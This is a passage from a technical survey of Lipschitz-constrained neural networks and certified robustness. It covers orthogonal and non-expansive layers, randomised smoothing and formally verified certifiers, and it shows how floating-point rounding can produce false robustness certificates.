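A composition of non-expansive layers is non-expansive, so it is enough to constrain each layer separately. Parseval networks, an early attempt, add a penalty to the loss for every weight matrix $W$:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2.$$

The subscript means that the penalty adds up the squares of all matrix entries. It is zero only if all singular values of $W$ equal one. Training usually doesn't quite reach zero, and small excesses multiply across layers. For example, 50 layers with a spectral norm of 1.01 each allow a gain of 1.64. The penalty alone therefore doesn't guarantee non-expansiveness, but we can compute the norms after training and divide the output by their product.

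A stricter method trains an unconstrained matrix $\theta$ and uses $W=\Phi(\theta)$ in the network, where $\Phi$ can only produce matrices with spectral norm at most one. Spectral normalisation, the simplest choice, divides $\theta$ by its spectral norm. Only signals along the direction that $\theta$ stretches most then keep their length, and the rest shrink. A signal scaled by a singular value of 0.5 in each of 20 layers shrinks about a millionfold.

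Orthogonal matrices avoid this loss because all their singular values are one. One formula that always produces them is the matrix exponential

$$\Phi(\theta)=\exp(\theta-\theta^\top).$$

In two dimensions, $\theta-\theta^\top$ contains one free number $t$, and its exponential is a rotation by the angle $t$. The layer remains a rotation however gradient descent changes $t$. After training, we can compute $W$ once and store it, so running the network takes no more computation than usual.

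Convolutions need an extra step, because a convolution with small weights can still have a large gain. A Fourier transform splits a convolution that wraps around at the image edges into one small matrix per frequency. The layer is non-expansive exactly when each of these matrices has spectral norm at most one. A filter that averages two neighbouring pixels meets this condition, but a filter that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour has a gain of 2 on a pattern that alternates between bright and dark, so its weights must be halved.

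The optimiser can also enforce the constraint by starting with orthogonal matrices and taking only steps that keep them orthogonal. Brau and colleagues know of no such step for convolution filters. LipNeXt, a 2026 architecture scaled to billions of parameters, avoids the problem by combining orthogonal matrices with shifts of the image. A shift only rearranges pixels, so it preserves all distances.

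### Residual layers with a limited step

An ordinary residual layer returns $x+g(x)$, which can double distances even if $g$ is non-expansive, as it does for $g(x)=x$. The following layer avoids this by subtracting a particular kind of correction:

$$f(x)=x-h\,A^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax+b).$$

Here $A$ is a weight matrix, $b$ a constant vector and $h$ a positive step size. The layer is non-expansive if

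$$h\le\frac{2}{\|A\|^2}.$$

To prove this, take two inputs that differ by $\Delta x$. Let $\Delta v=A\,\Delta x$ be the change before the ReLUs and $\Delta z$ the change after them. Each entry of $\Delta z$ lies between zero and the matching entry of $\Delta v$, so $\|\Delta z\|^2\le\Delta z^\top\Delta v$. Expanding the square of the output change gives

$$\begin{aligned}\|\Delta x-hA^\top\Delta z\|^2&=\|\Delta x\|^2-2h\,\Delta z^\top\Delta v+h^2\|A^\top\Delta z\|^2\\&\le\|\Delta x\|^2-h\,(2-h\|A\|^2)\,\|\Delta z\|^2.\end{aligned}$$

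If $h$ is at most $2/\|A\|^2$, the bracket is not negative and the output change is no longer than $\Delta x$.

The layer is one step of gradient descent on the convex function $\tfrac12\|\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax+b)\|^2$. Short gradient steps on a convex function never move two points further apart, but long ones can. With a single input, $A=1$ and $b=0$, the longest allowed step is $h=2$, and the layer returns $-|x|$, which preserves the distance between any two positive numbers. With $h=3$, the layer maps positive numbers $x$ to $-2x$ and doubles the distances between them.

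A single step size for the whole layer can be too small for some units. If three units have perpendicular weight vectors of lengths 1, 1 and 10, the squared spectral norm is 100, so $h$ can be at most 0.02, and the two small units barely affect the output. CPL, one of the designs that Brau and colleagues list, uses this common step at its largest allowed value. SLL, another design on their list, gives each unit its own step, equal to 2 divided by the sum of the absolute inner products between its weight vector and those of all units, including itself. In the example, the steps are 2, 2 and 0.02. SLL also needs no separate calculation of the spectral norm.

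### Denoisers that run repeatedly

Residual layers of this kind are the basis of NonExpNet, the non-expansive classifier from *Designing Stable Neural Networks using Convex Analysis and ODEs*. The same paper also uses them to remove noise from images. A trained denoiser $D$ can help to sharpen a blurred photograph $y$ if the blur is a known matrix $B$. Each round moves the current image towards one that would look like $y$ after blurring, then removes noise:

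$$x_{k+1}=D\big(x_k-\tau B^\top(Bx_k-y)\big).$$

The network may run hundreds of times on its own output, so small expansions build up. If each round enlarges a difference in some direction by 1%, the difference is about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 rounds. Low average gain on test images does not rule this out, because the iteration may drift to images unlike any in the test set.

Non-expansiveness alone does not guarantee convergence either. The map $x\mapsto-x$ is non-expansive, but repeating it switches forever between two points. A standard theorem guarantees convergence for a map of the form

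$$(1-\alpha)\,x+\alpha\,N(x),\qquad 0<\alpha<1,$$

where $N$ is non-expansive, provided that at least one point stays fixed. This is the averaged form that Combettes and Pesquet used for activations. For $N(x)=-x$ and $\alpha=0.4$, each round multiplies $x$ by 0.2, so the iteration quickly reaches zero.

The residual layer has this form if $h$ is strictly below its limit, with $\alpha=h\|A\|^2/2$. The deblurring step also has this form if $0<\tau<2/\|B\|^2$, and composing such maps gives another map of the same form. The iteration therefore converges if it has a fixed point. The theorem does not depend on how well the denoiser works, so the resulting image may still be poor.

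If a denoiser's Lipschitz constant is slightly too large, we cannot fix it by rescaling the output, as we could for a classifier, because that would darken the picture. Brau and colleagues describe a similar case in audio processing, where networks replace the nonlinear parts of a simulated circuit. The simulation repeats a calculation until the result settles, which happens if the combined map has a Lipschitz constant below one.

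### Training the bound down

Instead of imposing a fixed limit, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz verification of neural networks through training*, add the layer-product bound to the loss:

$$\text{loss}+\lambda\prod_\ell\|W_\ell\|.$$

The penalty lowers the bound partly by removing unnecessary stretching. In the earlier example, two layers double and halve coordinates and then reverse the change. Training can replace them with two identity matrices, which lowers the bound from 4 to 1 without changing any output. Kuang and colleagues prove that, for deep linear networks that compute the identity, the bound is smallest exactly when all singular values within each layer are equal. Their trained nonlinear networks came closer to this condition, with most singular values close to the largest in the same layer.

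They also replace each activation with the pair $(\cos v,\sin v)$. A ReLU that is inactive on all inputs contributes its full weight to the bound but nothing to the output. The squared slopes of the cosine and sine always sum to one, so no unit is ever inactive. Constant terms can also make parts of a network cancel without lowering the bound, but with this pair, the next weight matrix can absorb them.

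The lower bound in the MNIST results is the highest gain between two inputs that a search found in 20 runs.

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-product bound | 187.3 | 5.69 |
| Lower bound | 59.0 | 5.18 |
| Test error | 1.70% | 1.41% |
| Error under attack, radius 0.5 | 13.0% | 4.9% |

With the penalty, the upper bound is only 10% above the lower one. The true Lipschitz constant also fell at least tenfold, from 59 or more to 5.69 or less. But the penalised network is still expansive, because the search found a pair of inputs with a gain of 5.18. Dividing its logits by 5.69 gives a provably non-expansive network with the same predictions and a Lipschitz constant of at least 0.91. We could do the same to the network without the penalty, but that would divide its margins by 187.

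*LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) uses the training data to determine the Lipschitz limit $L$. The network's layers keep it within the current limit. After each pass through the training data, the method computes the temperature $T$, the divisor of the logits that makes the probabilities best fit held-out images, and replaces $L$ with $L/T$. For example, an overconfident network with a limit of 40 and a temperature of 1.25 gets a new limit of 32.

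On CIFAR-10, the limit settled near 34.7, and starting values from 0.01 to 10 led to final limits within 3% of each other. The limit settled at about 25 on CIFAR-100 and at 14.7 on Tiny-ImageNet, also far from one. A network with a fixed limit of one was underconfident, with an average confidence 23 percentage points below its accuracy of 63%. Non-expansive logits therefore conflict with well-calibrated probabilities on these data, unless we multiply the logits by a constant before the softmax.

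For very small networks, retraining can start from an adversarially trained network and provably improve a combined measure of its error and a bound on its gain. *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (Yin and Lesage-Landry, 2026) considers regression networks with one hidden layer. It minimises half the squared error plus a multiple of $\rho$, the square of the LipSDP bound on the gain. This problem is not convex, so ordinary training may not find the best weights. It becomes convex if we fix the outer weights, the LipSDP multipliers and which units are active on each training example. A solver can then find the best remaining weights exactly. The method alternates between this step and choosing better multipliers, and the objective never rises.

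Yin and Lesage-Landry tested networks with 100 hidden units on five datasets. On average, the objective ended 3.7% to 7.5% below the value an existing optimisation method had reached. The guarantee covers the sum of error and bound, so the bound could rise if the error fell by more. Proving non-expansiveness would require $\rho$ to be at most one. Adding this as a constraint would keep the problem convex, but the starting network would have to satisfy it. The results also depend on the starting network's activation patterns. When they used a random half of these patterns, the objective was often higher than before, and on two datasets it roughly doubled.

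### Transformers with enforced bounds

Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, so a transformer's architecture must change before training can enforce a bound. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) modifies the attention and the residual connections, removes the usual normalisation layers and limits the weight matrices after every training step. One of its methods reduces the singular values that are too large and leaves the small ones almost unchanged. It works with Muon, an optimiser whose weight updates have a known spectral norm, so the method can offset the growth that each update might cause.

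A transformer with two million parameters and a bound below 2 predicted the next piece of text in Shakespeare's works with 60% accuracy. On internet text, a transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21.2% accuracy, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. To match the baseline, Newhouse and colleagues had to loosen the limits until the certified bound was $10^{264}$.

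Such a bound is too large to usefully limit the gain, though the network may be far less sensitive than it suggests. On one batch of text, the largest internal value in this transformer was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Newhouse and colleagues measure changes by their root mean square instead of their Euclidean length, so their bounds must be converted before being compared with one. They also trained a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 15.2 in this measure. Because the network has 3,072 inputs and ten logits, its Euclidean bound is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{3072/10}$, or about 17.5. The resulting bound of 0.87 proves that the network is non-expansive on the scale of the inputs it receives. The network classified only about 45% of the images correctly.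 An ordinarily trained network with the same accuracy had a bound of 7,619, or about 435 in the Euclidean norm, and lost accuracy faster under attack.

### Averaging over random noise

Randomised smoothing is the only one of these methods that can leave an adversarially trained network's weights untouched. It adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and averages the outputs. Let $f$ be any score between 0 and 1, such as a softmax probability, or a vote that is 1 if the network chooses a given class and 0 otherwise. The smoothed score is

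$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\sigma z)\big],$$

where the entries of $z$ are independent standard normal numbers and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Moving $x$ shifts the bell-shaped weights of the average, and these weights change smoothly even if $f$ jumps. Differentiating them gives the slope of $g$ in the direction of a unit vector $u$:

$$u^\top\nabla g(x)=\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\sigma z)\,(u^\top z)\big].$$

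Since $f$ is never larger than one in absolute value, the slope is at most

$$\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb{E}\,|u^\top z|=\frac1\sigma\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\approx\frac{0.8}{\sigma},$$

because $u^\top z$ is a standard normal number. The smoothed score is therefore non-expansive if $\sigma$ is at least about 0.8, whatever network it came from.

The constant can be halved by subtracting one half from $f$. This does not change the slope, because $u^\top z$ averages to zero, and the shifted score is at most one half in absolute value. A single score is therefore non-expansive for $\sigma$ of about 0.4 or more. No smaller value works for every $f$, because smoothing a step from 0 to 1 gives a slope equal to the halved bound at the step. If several class scores always add up to one, as probabilities and votes do, the Lipschitz constant of the vector of scores is at most $1/(\sigma\sqrt\pi)$, or about $0.56/\sigma$.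 Noise with $\sigma=0.8$ therefore makes this vector non-expansive.

Noise with $\sigma=0.8$ nearly hides a small photograph. For an image with 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, the noise typically has a length of 44, while the two most different images possible are 55 apart. The theorem still holds, but a network that has not been trained on such noise may classify the noisy copies almost at random. Even when the noise is weak, the smoothed classifier can predict differently from the original, so its proof does not apply to the original.

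Certifying a prediction does not require a slope below one. Suppose that $\sigma=0.25$ and that the two leading classes receive 90% and 10% of the votes. The difference between their smoothed scores is 0.8 and can fall by at most 3.19 per unit of distance, which certifies a radius of 0.25. Brau and colleagues derive a better certificate by first applying $\Psi^{-1}$, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, to each score. The transformed scores have a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$, and the certified radius is

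$$\frac\sigma2\Big(\Psi^{-1}(p_A)-\Psi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the smoothed scores of the top two classes. For the example, this gives 0.32.

The bound on the slope holds with certainty, but nobody can compute the smoothed scores of a deep network exactly, so a program estimates them by running the network on a finite number of noisy copies of the input. If all of 1,000 copies receive the same class, we can say with 99.9% confidence that the true share of noisy copies receiving that class is above 99.3%. For $\sigma=0.5$, this certifies a radius of 1.23. If 10,000 copies all agree, the radius rises to 1.60 at the same confidence, but the calculation takes ten times as long. In either case, there is up to a 0.1% chance that the lower bound on the share is too high, in which case the certified radius may be too large.

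Only the exact average is proven to be non-expansive, and the estimate can expand the distance between inputs. With 10,000 votes and a true share of one half, the estimate has a standard error of 0.005, so two runs on inputs only 0.001 apart would typically differ by about 0.007, an apparent gain of 7. Using the same noise for both inputs would reduce the random differences, but the estimate would still jump whenever a noisy copy crossed a decision boundary.

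### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Chiron and colleagues compared networks with built-in Lipschitz limits against an adversarially trained one on CIFAR-10. All were versions of an 18-layer residual network, and all perturbations were measured in the Euclidean norm. The offset in the last row is subtracted from the correct class's logit during training, so the network must achieve a larger margin.

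| Network | Unperturbed accuracy | Under attack, radius 0.5 | Certified, radius 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.95% | 0.28% | – |
| Adversarial training | 86.99% | 61.88% | – |
| Limit 1 | 63.14% | 47.45% | 55.89% |
| Limit 4 | 78.17% | 51.80% | 62.12% |
| Limit 16 | 85.49% | 46.14% | 47.20% |
| Limit 128 | 88.55% | 32.76% | 0.77% |
| LiST, no offset | 86.59% | 43.29% | 34.52% |
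| LiST, offset 3 | 76.93% | 53.04% | 63.06% |

The last two columns use different radii (36/255 is about 0.14). The highest certified accuracy, 63.06%, is slightly above the adversarially trained network's 61.88%, but it applies to much smaller perturbations.

We can still compare the networks at the same radius. A network's certified accuracy cannot exceed its accuracy under attack, so LiST with an offset of 3 has a certified accuracy of at most 53.04% at radius 0.5. The adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack at that radius is 61.88%, which is at least 8.8 percentage points higher. At radius 36/255, its accuracy under attack must lie between 61.88% and its unperturbed accuracy of 86.99%. Linear interpolation gives about 80%, which would be roughly 17 points above the best certified result in the table.

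Part of this difference may come from the certificates rather than the networks. With a Lipschitz limit of 128, 32.76% of the images withstood attacks at radius 0.5, so at least that share should withstand them at 36/255, yet the certified accuracy at that smaller radius is only 0.77%. The margin certificate is calculated as if the network reached its Lipschitz limit near every image, although the network may be steepest elsewhere. But the lead of 8.8 points at radius 0.5 remains when both networks face the same attack, so loose certificates cannot explain the whole difference.

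### Explanations for the gap

One possibility is that non-expansive networks cannot represent good enough classifiers. In principle they can. For two classes, consider the score

$$s(x)=\tfrac12\big(\text{distance from }x\text{ to class }B-\text{distance from }x\text{ to class }A\big),$$

where each distance is to the nearest image of that class. Distances are non-expansive functions, so $s$ is too. If images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, $s$ classifies all of them correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images are separated widely enough for this at the usual radii.

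The remaining question is whether networks built from constrained layers can learn such functions. Stacks of ReLU layers with limited norms cannot represent $|x|$ while keeping a slope of size one everywhere. GroupSort networks can, since sorting values preserves distances locally. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem that non-expansive residual networks with ReLUs can approximate any non-expansive function with a single output on a bounded region. The residual connection helps because it lets a single layer return $-|x|$ when it takes the longest allowed step. In a comparison by Prach and colleagues, residual connections also improved certified networks in practice.

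Replacing ReLU with MaxMin, which sorts values in pairs, raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 from 54.3% to 60.7% for the method that removes inactive units before multiplying the layer norms. Limited expressiveness can thus explain part of the gap for a particular architecture. The approximation theorems make this explanation less convincing in general, but they do not bound the size of the network required, and whether they extend to functions with several outputs is an open question.

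The choice of loss has a larger effect in the table. The limit only sets the scale of the logits, so the networks with different limits could all have represented the same classifiers. They differ in how strongly the loss penalises small margins. Certifying a radius of 36/255 requires a margin of 0.2 in a non-expansive network and 25.6 in a network with a limit of 128. A quarter of the latter margin already gives a two-class cross-entropy of 0.0017, so increasing the margin further barely reduces the loss. Certified accuracy was below 1% at a limit of 128 and 62% at a limit of 4.

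Too low a limit has the opposite problem. At a limit of one, the loss falls almost linearly as the margin grows, so enlarging a margin that is already sufficient lowers the loss nearly as much as correcting a mistake. Accuracy on unperturbed images was only 63% at that limit. Other losses are designed to avoid both problems. The one used with BRONet, a 2025 architecture, puts less weight on images whose margin is already large enough. Chiron and colleagues did not match the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack with any of the limits and offsets they tried.

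The remaining explanation is a shortage of data. The distance-based score above fits every training image, but it may classify new photographs poorly. According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found in 2025 that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five percentage points of certified accuracy. If that trend continued, a gain of 17 points would take about ten times as much data. Artificially generated images have already raised certified accuracy by up to eight points, so such networks can exceed the 63% in the table.

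More training data does not automatically raise certified accuracy. With LiST and no offset, increasing the training set from 10,000 to 50,000 images raised the Lipschitz limit from 15.7 to 34.7. Accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 77% to 87%, but certified accuracy fell from 37.6% to 25.8%. The same setting gave 34.5% in the main comparison, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but neither figure is an improvement. The additional data did not make the network more robust because the loss did not require larger margins.

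Adversarial training also benefits from more data. Brau and colleagues report that a network trained on 300 million generated images reached 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. That result is for maximum-norm perturbations, so it is not comparable with the Euclidean figures above. The study behind it predicts that accuracy will level off at around 90%, and that reaching this level would take about a billion times as much computation. If both kinds of network improve with more data, the certified ones must improve faster to catch up.

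## Machine-checked proofs and rounding errors

The proofs described so far could contain mistakes, and they assume that networks compute with exact real numbers. A computer can check the proofs, and researchers have verified a small robustness certifier this way. But deployed networks round almost every result, and rounding can make a network expansive even if it is provably non-expansive in exact arithmetic. Proofs about deployed networks therefore need an extra term for the rounding error.

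### Three kinds of formal proof

Researchers use "formal proof" for three things. One is a theorem proved on paper, such as the margin certificate. Readers have to trust that every step is right and that the assumptions hold for their network.

A solver can also return a bound for one particular network. Relying on that bound means trusting the theorem behind the method, the code that implements the method and the numerical software that the code calls. LipSDP, for example, is based on a correct theorem but returned some false bounds in Splittgerber's tests.

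In a machine-checked proof, a program checks every logical step. Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle do this with a small core program called the kernel. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, passes the statements to an automatic solver, so its users must also trust the solver. People still have to check the definitions, the axioms (statements the program accepts without proof) and whether the theorem answers their question.

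*Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks* (Goujon, 2026) gives a Lean proof about plain ReLU networks in which every weight matrix has spectral norm at most one. On any closed and bounded set of inputs, these networks can approximate all non-expansive functions as closely as desired, including those with several outputs, a case that Brau and colleagues had described as unknown. The proof moves sample points from $(x,0)$ to $(0,f(x))$ in many small rotations, each of which shrinks them slightly. Ten rotations keep 88% of the output's size, and 1,000 keep 99.9%.

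Lean checked the proof, which uses only Lean's standard axioms. A reader therefore needs to check the definition of the networks and the statement of the theorem, but not the argument, so it doesn't matter that Goujon developed the proof with help from a large language model. The theorem holds for networks of any size in the class it defines, but it does not bound the gain of any trained network outside that class.

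### A certifier verified in Dafny

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, verified a working program instead of a general theorem. The program first computes an upper bound $s_\ell$ on the spectral norm of each of the $n$ weight matrices except the last. For every pair of classes $i$ and $j$, it then calculates

$$L_{ij}=s_1s_2\cdots s_{n-1}\,\|w_i-w_j\|,$$

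where $w_i$ is row $i$ of the last matrix. This number limits how fast the difference between the two logits can change. The program computes these bounds once per network.

To certify an output at radius $\varepsilon$, the program checks that the predicted class $j$ leads every other class $i$ by more than $\varepsilon L_{ij}$. If $L_{ij}$ is 3 and the radius is 0.3, the lead must be above 0.9. Each output takes about 8 milliseconds.

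Dafny verified two main guarantees:

- The number that the program returns for a matrix is never below the matrix's spectral norm.
- If the program certifies an output, no input within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original gets a different class.

The proofs use three standard facts about vectors and matrices as axioms. The program calculates with exact fractions, so rounding in its own arithmetic cannot invalidate a certificate.

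The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without constant terms. Tobler and colleagues tested it on networks trained with a method developed by Leino and colleagues, which uses estimates of the same Lipschitz bounds to increase robustness. The table compares the certifier's results with those of the unverified code that came with that method.

| Data | Hidden layers | Radius | Time to compute bounds | Certified | Certified by unverified code | Certified and correct |
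|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 0.3 | 17 minutes | 95.74% | 95.76% | 95.40% |
| Fashion MNIST | 12 | 0.25 | 20 minutes | 83.65% | 83.70% | 79.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.141 | 19 hours | 46.12% | 46.42% | 35.95% |

The verified program certified almost as many images as the unverified code. On MNIST, attacks showed that at most 97.46% of the test images could be robust, so the robust images that the certifier missed made up at most 1.72% of the test set.

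The unverified code also had flaws that an attacker could exploit. It certified any output whose logits were all equal, at every radius, even though the slightest change could break the tie. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which leaves the true Lipschitz constants essentially unchanged, but the code then computed constants that were far too small. It reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 MNIST test images were classified correctly and robustly at radius 1.58, but attacks changed the class of 8,682 images that it had certified.

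Applying the verified norm calculation to every layer would also give a verified layer-product bound on the whole network's gain, but verifying the code does not make that bound tighter.

### Estimates that approach the norm from below

Many programs estimate the spectral norm with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by $M^\top M$ and measures how much $M$ stretches the result. Each estimate is the gain for one particular vector, so in exact arithmetic it can never exceed the true norm. Take the matrix

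$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1.1&0\\0&0.9\end{pmatrix},$$

which has spectral norm 1.1, and start from the vector $(1,3)$. The last column shows a different method, Gram iteration.

| Rounds | Power method | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.922 | 1.421 |
| 1 | 0.943 | 1.207 |
| 2 | 0.976 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 1.015 | 1.103 |

If we stopped the power method after two rounds, we would wrongly conclude that this layer is non-expansive. If we started from $(0,1)$, the estimate would stay at 0.9 no matter how many rounds we ran.

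An estimate $s$ becomes a certified bound if we can prove that $s^2I-M^\top M$ has no negative eigenvalue. For $s=1.015$, one eigenvalue is $1.030-1.21$, which is negative, so the check fails. For $s=1.11$, the eigenvalues are 0.022 and 0.422. Both are positive, which proves that the norm of $M$ is at most 1.11.

The Dafny program uses Gram iteration, which replaces $M$ with $M^\top M$ in each round, squaring all the singular values. The program then takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never below the spectral norm, and takes further roots to undo the squaring. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) proved in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* that the result is an upper bound after every round. In one of their tests, Gram iteration converged in fewer than 12 rounds, while the power method had not converged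 after 2,000.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, so a program that rounds must account for rounding errors. The Dafny program truncates the entries to 16 decimal places in each iteration and adds a bound on the resulting error. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, extends the idea to ordinary 64-bit arithmetic. The change reduced the calculation time for the CIFAR-10 network from many hours to 19.5 seconds, with practically the same bounds.

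### How rounding breaks non-expansiveness

In exact arithmetic, the small network

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-1$$

returns $x$ for every $x\ge-1$, so its gain there is one. Most networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers (float32), which cannot represent any number between 1 and $1+2^{-23}$. For the input $2^{-24}$, the sum $x+1$ rounds down to 1 and the output is 0. For the next larger float32 input, $2^{-24}+2^{-47}$, the sum rounds up and the output is $2^{-23}$. The gain between these two inputs is

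$$\frac{2^{-23}}{2^{-47}}=2^{24}\approx16.8\text{ million}.$$

Rounding can thus move the output by a fixed amount however close the inputs are. We can still prove a weaker property. Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the exact network, and suppose that rounding never moves the output by more than $D$. The output $\hat F$ of the deployed network then satisfies

$$\|\hat F(x)-\hat F(x')\|\le L\,\|x-x'\|+2D.$$

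In the example, $D$ is $2^{-24}$ for inputs between 0 and 1, so the outputs are at most about 0.00000012 further apart than the inputs.

Murray tested whether such errors lead to false certificates from the Dafny-verified method. For each of the three networks in the table above, a search found 30 pairs of inputs where the certifier had declared one input robust at a radius that included the other, but the float32 network classified them differently. The inputs in each pair were at most about 0.000002 apart. At the standard radii, Murray found no false certificates for test images.

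Someone who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and adjusted the constant terms of the output layer to cancel the effect. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. In float32, cancelling the large numbers leaves rounding errors. The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within a distance of 0.3 that the network classified differently. A similar change to the CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates. The Dafny theorem does not cover these altered networks because it excludes constant terms, but the 30 pairs for each original network show that the problem does not depend on constant terms.

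The result can also depend on the order of the calculation. In float32, $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ is 0 when computed from left to right, but $2^{24}-2^{24}+1$ is 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used such sums to hide backdoors in an MNIST network. With the same graphics processor and software, one altered network classified 98.11% of images correctly in batches of ten but only 0.11% one at a time. None of the eight verifiers they tested detected all the backdoors.

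### Certificates that allow for rounding

To bound the rounding error, Murray follows it through the network. If $D_{\ell-1}$ limits the error before layer $\ell$, the limit after the layer is

$$D_\ell=\alpha_\ell D_{\ell-1}+\beta_\ell.$$

The factor $\alpha_\ell$ accounts for how much the layer can enlarge existing errors, and is slightly larger than the layer's spectral norm. The term $\beta_\ell$ covers new rounding errors and grows with the size of the layer's inputs and the number of products it adds up. A certificate now requires the predicted class to lead by more than $\varepsilon L_{ij}$ plus the possible rounding errors at the original input and at any other point in the ball. The method also checks that no number becomes too large for the format.

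The share of certified test images fell only from 95.74% to 95.50% on MNIST and from 83.65% to 82.16% on Fashion MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, because CIFAR-10 images have large norms relative to the radius, and larger inputs allow larger rounding errors. Also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic gives a tighter limit on the float32 errors, which raised the CIFAR-10 share to 32.95%. With 16-bit numbers, the method certified no images.

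Murray checked the theory in Rocq, another proof assistant, using ten axioms about the spectral norm. The theorem accounts for rounding in the network, which the Dafny certifier's theorem ignores. However, the program that applies Murray's theory is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python, whereas the Dafny certifier's code is verified. Murray's error bound holds for any order of summation, although the Rocq proof covers only one. The bound would therefore account for the order effects that Szász and colleagues exploited, but not for hardware that departs from standard arithmetic.

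### Checking solvers and deployed code

A solver does not have to be trustworthy if its answer is easy to check. For the network that doubles and halves coordinates and then reverses the change, LipSDP finds multipliers of 0.5 and 8 and a bound of one. Substituting these numbers into its condition gives

$$\big(\Delta x_1-\tfrac12\Delta z_1\big)^2+\big(\Delta x_2-2\Delta z_2\big)^2\ge0,$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$ are the changes in the inputs and the ReLU outputs. A sum of squares is never negative, so the bound is correct however the solver found the multipliers. An exact check of this kind would have rejected LipSDP's false bounds.

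Some robustness verifiers produce proofs that a separate program can check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that the checker built into the verifier Marabou uses floating-point arithmetic. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes the first formally certified checker. The proofs can be extremely large, but *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports average size reductions of 37% to 82%. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) instead uses Dafny to verify a model of the core partitioning algorithm in the verifier VeRAPAk.

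*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines networks, bounds and certificate checks in Lean. Lean's kernel cannot check calculations that use Lean's fast built-in floating-point numbers, so the paper also provides a bit-by-bit model of float32. One step in the design of a neural controller took about 1,212 seconds with this model and 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python software. In a test of 30 properties of MNIST networks, the Lean tools confirmed six and an external tool reported 13 as safe. The Lean tools used the fast built-in numbers for this test, so even the six confirmed results depend on arithmetic that the kernel did not check.

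Verifying the deployed code directly would avoid the difference between exact and rounded networks, but current tools are not reliable enough. Manino, Farias and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 C programs, including networks with limited Lipschitz constants (*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, 2025). On average, the verifiers gave correct answers for 11% of the programs and wrong answers for 3%.
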